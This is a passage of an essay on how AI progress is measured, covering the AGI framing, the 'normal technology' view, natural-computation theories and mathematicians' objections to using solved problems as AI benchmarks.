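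Similarly, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. In Mounk's July 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects AI's effects to arrive "over a period of decades, not months or years".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AGI is not a milestone" that reaching AGI would not cause any sudden change. If they are right, AGI is a poor measure of progress. Counting users gives a very different picture of 2026 from counting solved problems. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. But adoption can also be quick, as it was among mathematicians in 2026.

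TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that benefits and risks are realized "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". This distinction seems too sharp, because a laboratory can use a model in its own research before any customer sees it. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that such internal use already matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's work in 2026 extends their original view without retracting it. Their *At a glance* lists a June essay arguing that AI will not replace software engineers and an August essay saying that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The latter may soon change. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But those tasks were already defined,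 and completing them is easier than deciding what to study.

The two made a more useful addition in 2026, a pair of new measures. In February they published work on the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it. In April they helped launch CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy tasks. Reliability affects adoption directly. If an agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 95% right, someone still has to check them all to find the 50 mistakes, and the company may save very little.

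theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can. If it will, it can also manage other AIs and do the work of adopting them, so many of the bottlenecks would shrink. A company could record people doing whatever job remained and train the next model on the recordings. Capability would not remove every delay, since a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or not. But theahura is right about the crux, and it is close to the question of whether AGI is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor can replace AGI as a measure of progress, but they still need a view about it to predict what will happen.

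### Intelligence as computation found in nature

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, both senior executives at Google, go further in *AI Is Evolving* and propose a new account of what computing and intelligence are. They argue that computation existed in nature long before anyone built a computer. In 1951, two years before biologists discovered the structure of DNA, John von Neumann worked out that a complex organism would need a set of instructions for building itself, a machine to carry them out and a way to copy them. This matches a Turing machine reading its tape.

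An experiment by Agüera y Arcas's team at Google shows how such a system could arise by accident:

1. The researchers fill a simulated "soup" with strings of 64 random bytes. Only 8 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions in a very simple programming language, so a string starts with about two instructions on average (64 × 8/256).
2. They pick two strings at random, join them and run the result as a program, which can change the bytes.
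3. They separate the strings, return them to the soup and repeat.

Little seems to happen at first. After a few million interactions, strings that copy themselves appear, and the soup changes abruptly, like water freezing. Nobody designed the program to favour copying, but a string that copies itself is more likely to last.

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe brains as another case of natural computing, and they expect "neural" computers within a few years. These would have millions of processing nodes per square centimetre, all working at once on data stored nearby, and would learn from experience instead of running programs.

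The account proposes no new measure of progress. It suggests that AGI "may already be here" and that people keep raising the standard for it. If general intelligence is common in nature, reaching it is less of a landmark, which could weaken the case for measuring progress by AGI. But companies that believed AGI had arrived would probably aim for superintelligence instead. The account is also very broad. If cells, brains and societies all compute, calling something a computation gives an engineer little help in improving it. The soup experiment shows that self-copying programs can emerge from randomness, but this does not help to compare two AI systems.

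### Mathematicians and solved problems

Some mathematicians have rejected a measure of AI progress. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao, one of the 25, posted on his blog. It says that AI companies are harming mathematics by using mathematical problems as a benchmark.

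The medallists see a solved problem as a "tool and proxy" for understanding. People nearly always needed a new idea to solve a famous problem. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. AI can now supply the answer without the new idea or the discussion and simplification that followed. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, says that an airdrop onto the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it.

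The measure failed because AI became very good at meeting it, without any change in hardware. AGI could fail as a measure in the same way. If a system passed an agreed test for AGI and still could not run a small business, people would lose interest in the test.

Tao went further in October, telling an audience at Caltech that more "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harmful to the field, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

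More than 7,200 people endorsed the declaration within five days, but mathematicians are not unanimous. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that there is a crisis but did not sign. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) explains that some mathematicians value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He did not want to tell the first group, which includes him, that their attitude was wrong.

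Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains sharper criticism. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, points out that universities have long judged people by their lists of publications. He says it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once required great skill but can now be done with a satellite receiver.

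Doğan wanted the medallists to propose a new system of rewards. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests one in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it* (2026). He wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea. While a proof can start with a definition that seems arbitrary, a motivated explanation may introduce the definition only after showing the problem it solves, and may start with a simple idea that turns out to be wrong.

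A reader can check such an explanation by asking where each new idea came from. This is less exact than checking a proof, and Sanderson accepts that no computer program will ever certify the result. Current incentives also discourage people from writing these explanations. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, and said winning the Fields Medal had made him feel freer to do so.

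Calegari (2026) gives practical advice in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, noting that mathematicians cannot control trillion-dollar companies but do decide whom they hire, what they publish and how they train students. OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on October 6, less than four weeks after the declaration, and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

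The companies had good reasons to carry on. The mathematician Michael Harris says in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the industry sees proving theorems as a key step towards more general reasoning. He also told AFP that the main laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). A solved problem can be a fairly good measure of AI even if it is a bad measure of mathematics. Tao seems to accept both points, since he signed the declaration and supported the Royal Society letter five days later.

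### In defence of a shared target

A shared target makes forecasts easier to compare. When Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward in November 2026, readers could see how much their views had changed because the milestones had stayed roughly the same. A field with 50 goals would have 50 forecasts, and forecasters might miss the possibility that one system would reach most of the goals at about the same time.

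The possibility of one system with many abilities matters most for safety. A government can prepare separately for AI that hacks computers, designs viruses or does research. But a system that could do all three, and choose when to use each ability, would be harder to contain than three separate tools. Dropping the term "AGI" would not remove that capability, so planners would still need a name for it.

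Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that planners should describe the dangerous combination directly. That would usually be better, and it would be compatible with dropping AGI as a goal, because a government can prepare for something without wanting anyone to build it. The need to plan for AGI is therefore a good reason to keep the concept, though not to make it the aim of AI research.

The legal argument for keeping AGI as a measure is weaker. Contracts and statutes need a test that a court can apply, and people have not agreed on one for AGI, as OpenAI and Microsoft found. The European Union's threshold for risky models does not refer to AGI.

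### What keeps the framing in place

The AGI framing has strong support from companies, investors and governments. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. With a goal like this, managers have a deadline and staff know which results to report. The goal is narrower than AGI, but people care about it mainly because an automated researcher could help build everything else.

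The amounts of money are enormous. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that rate of revenue, the commitments equal

895 / (4 × 17) ≈ 13 years

of sales. They make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast, which is easier to believe if AI will soon do most cognitive work. A company in this position can't easily announce that distance from AGI no longer matters.

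Governments have adopted the language too. The Washington Examiner reported in October 2026 that President Trump had announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. It is hard to tell from the name alone how the task force will judge progress, and Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" three weeks earlier. But officials in a body with that name will find it natural to ask who is closest to superintelligence.

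### What a replacement would need

A replacement would need a measure that people can apply, an institution that uses it to make decisions, and money that follows those decisions.

| Proposal | Measure | Institution | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI framing | Milestones, benchmarks, training computation | AI companies, forecasters, some government bodies | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| AI as normal technology | Adoption, reliability, effects on work | Survey firms and researchers, but no lead body | Customers' spending, in part |
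| Benefit to human beings | No single one | None for the whole field | Scattered grants |
| Natural computation | None yet | A team at Google | Part of Google's research budget |
| Motivated explanation, in mathematics | Readers' judgement | Universities and journals, if they choose | Salaries and posts |

Japan's Fifth Generation project had all three, but its measure fell out of use soon after the project ended because few people outside it had any use for the machines. A new measure therefore also has to track something people will still want after the original sponsor leaves.

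Adoption and reliability come closest to replacing AGI as the measure of progress, because customers already care about both and pay for them. A large buyer, such as a national health service, could publish how often each AI system made mistakes in its hospitals and buy only from the suppliers whose systems made the fewest. Suppliers would then have a reason to compete to lower that number. But they could still describe every improvement as a step towards AGI, and investors who expect AGI may matter more to most AI companies than any one customer.
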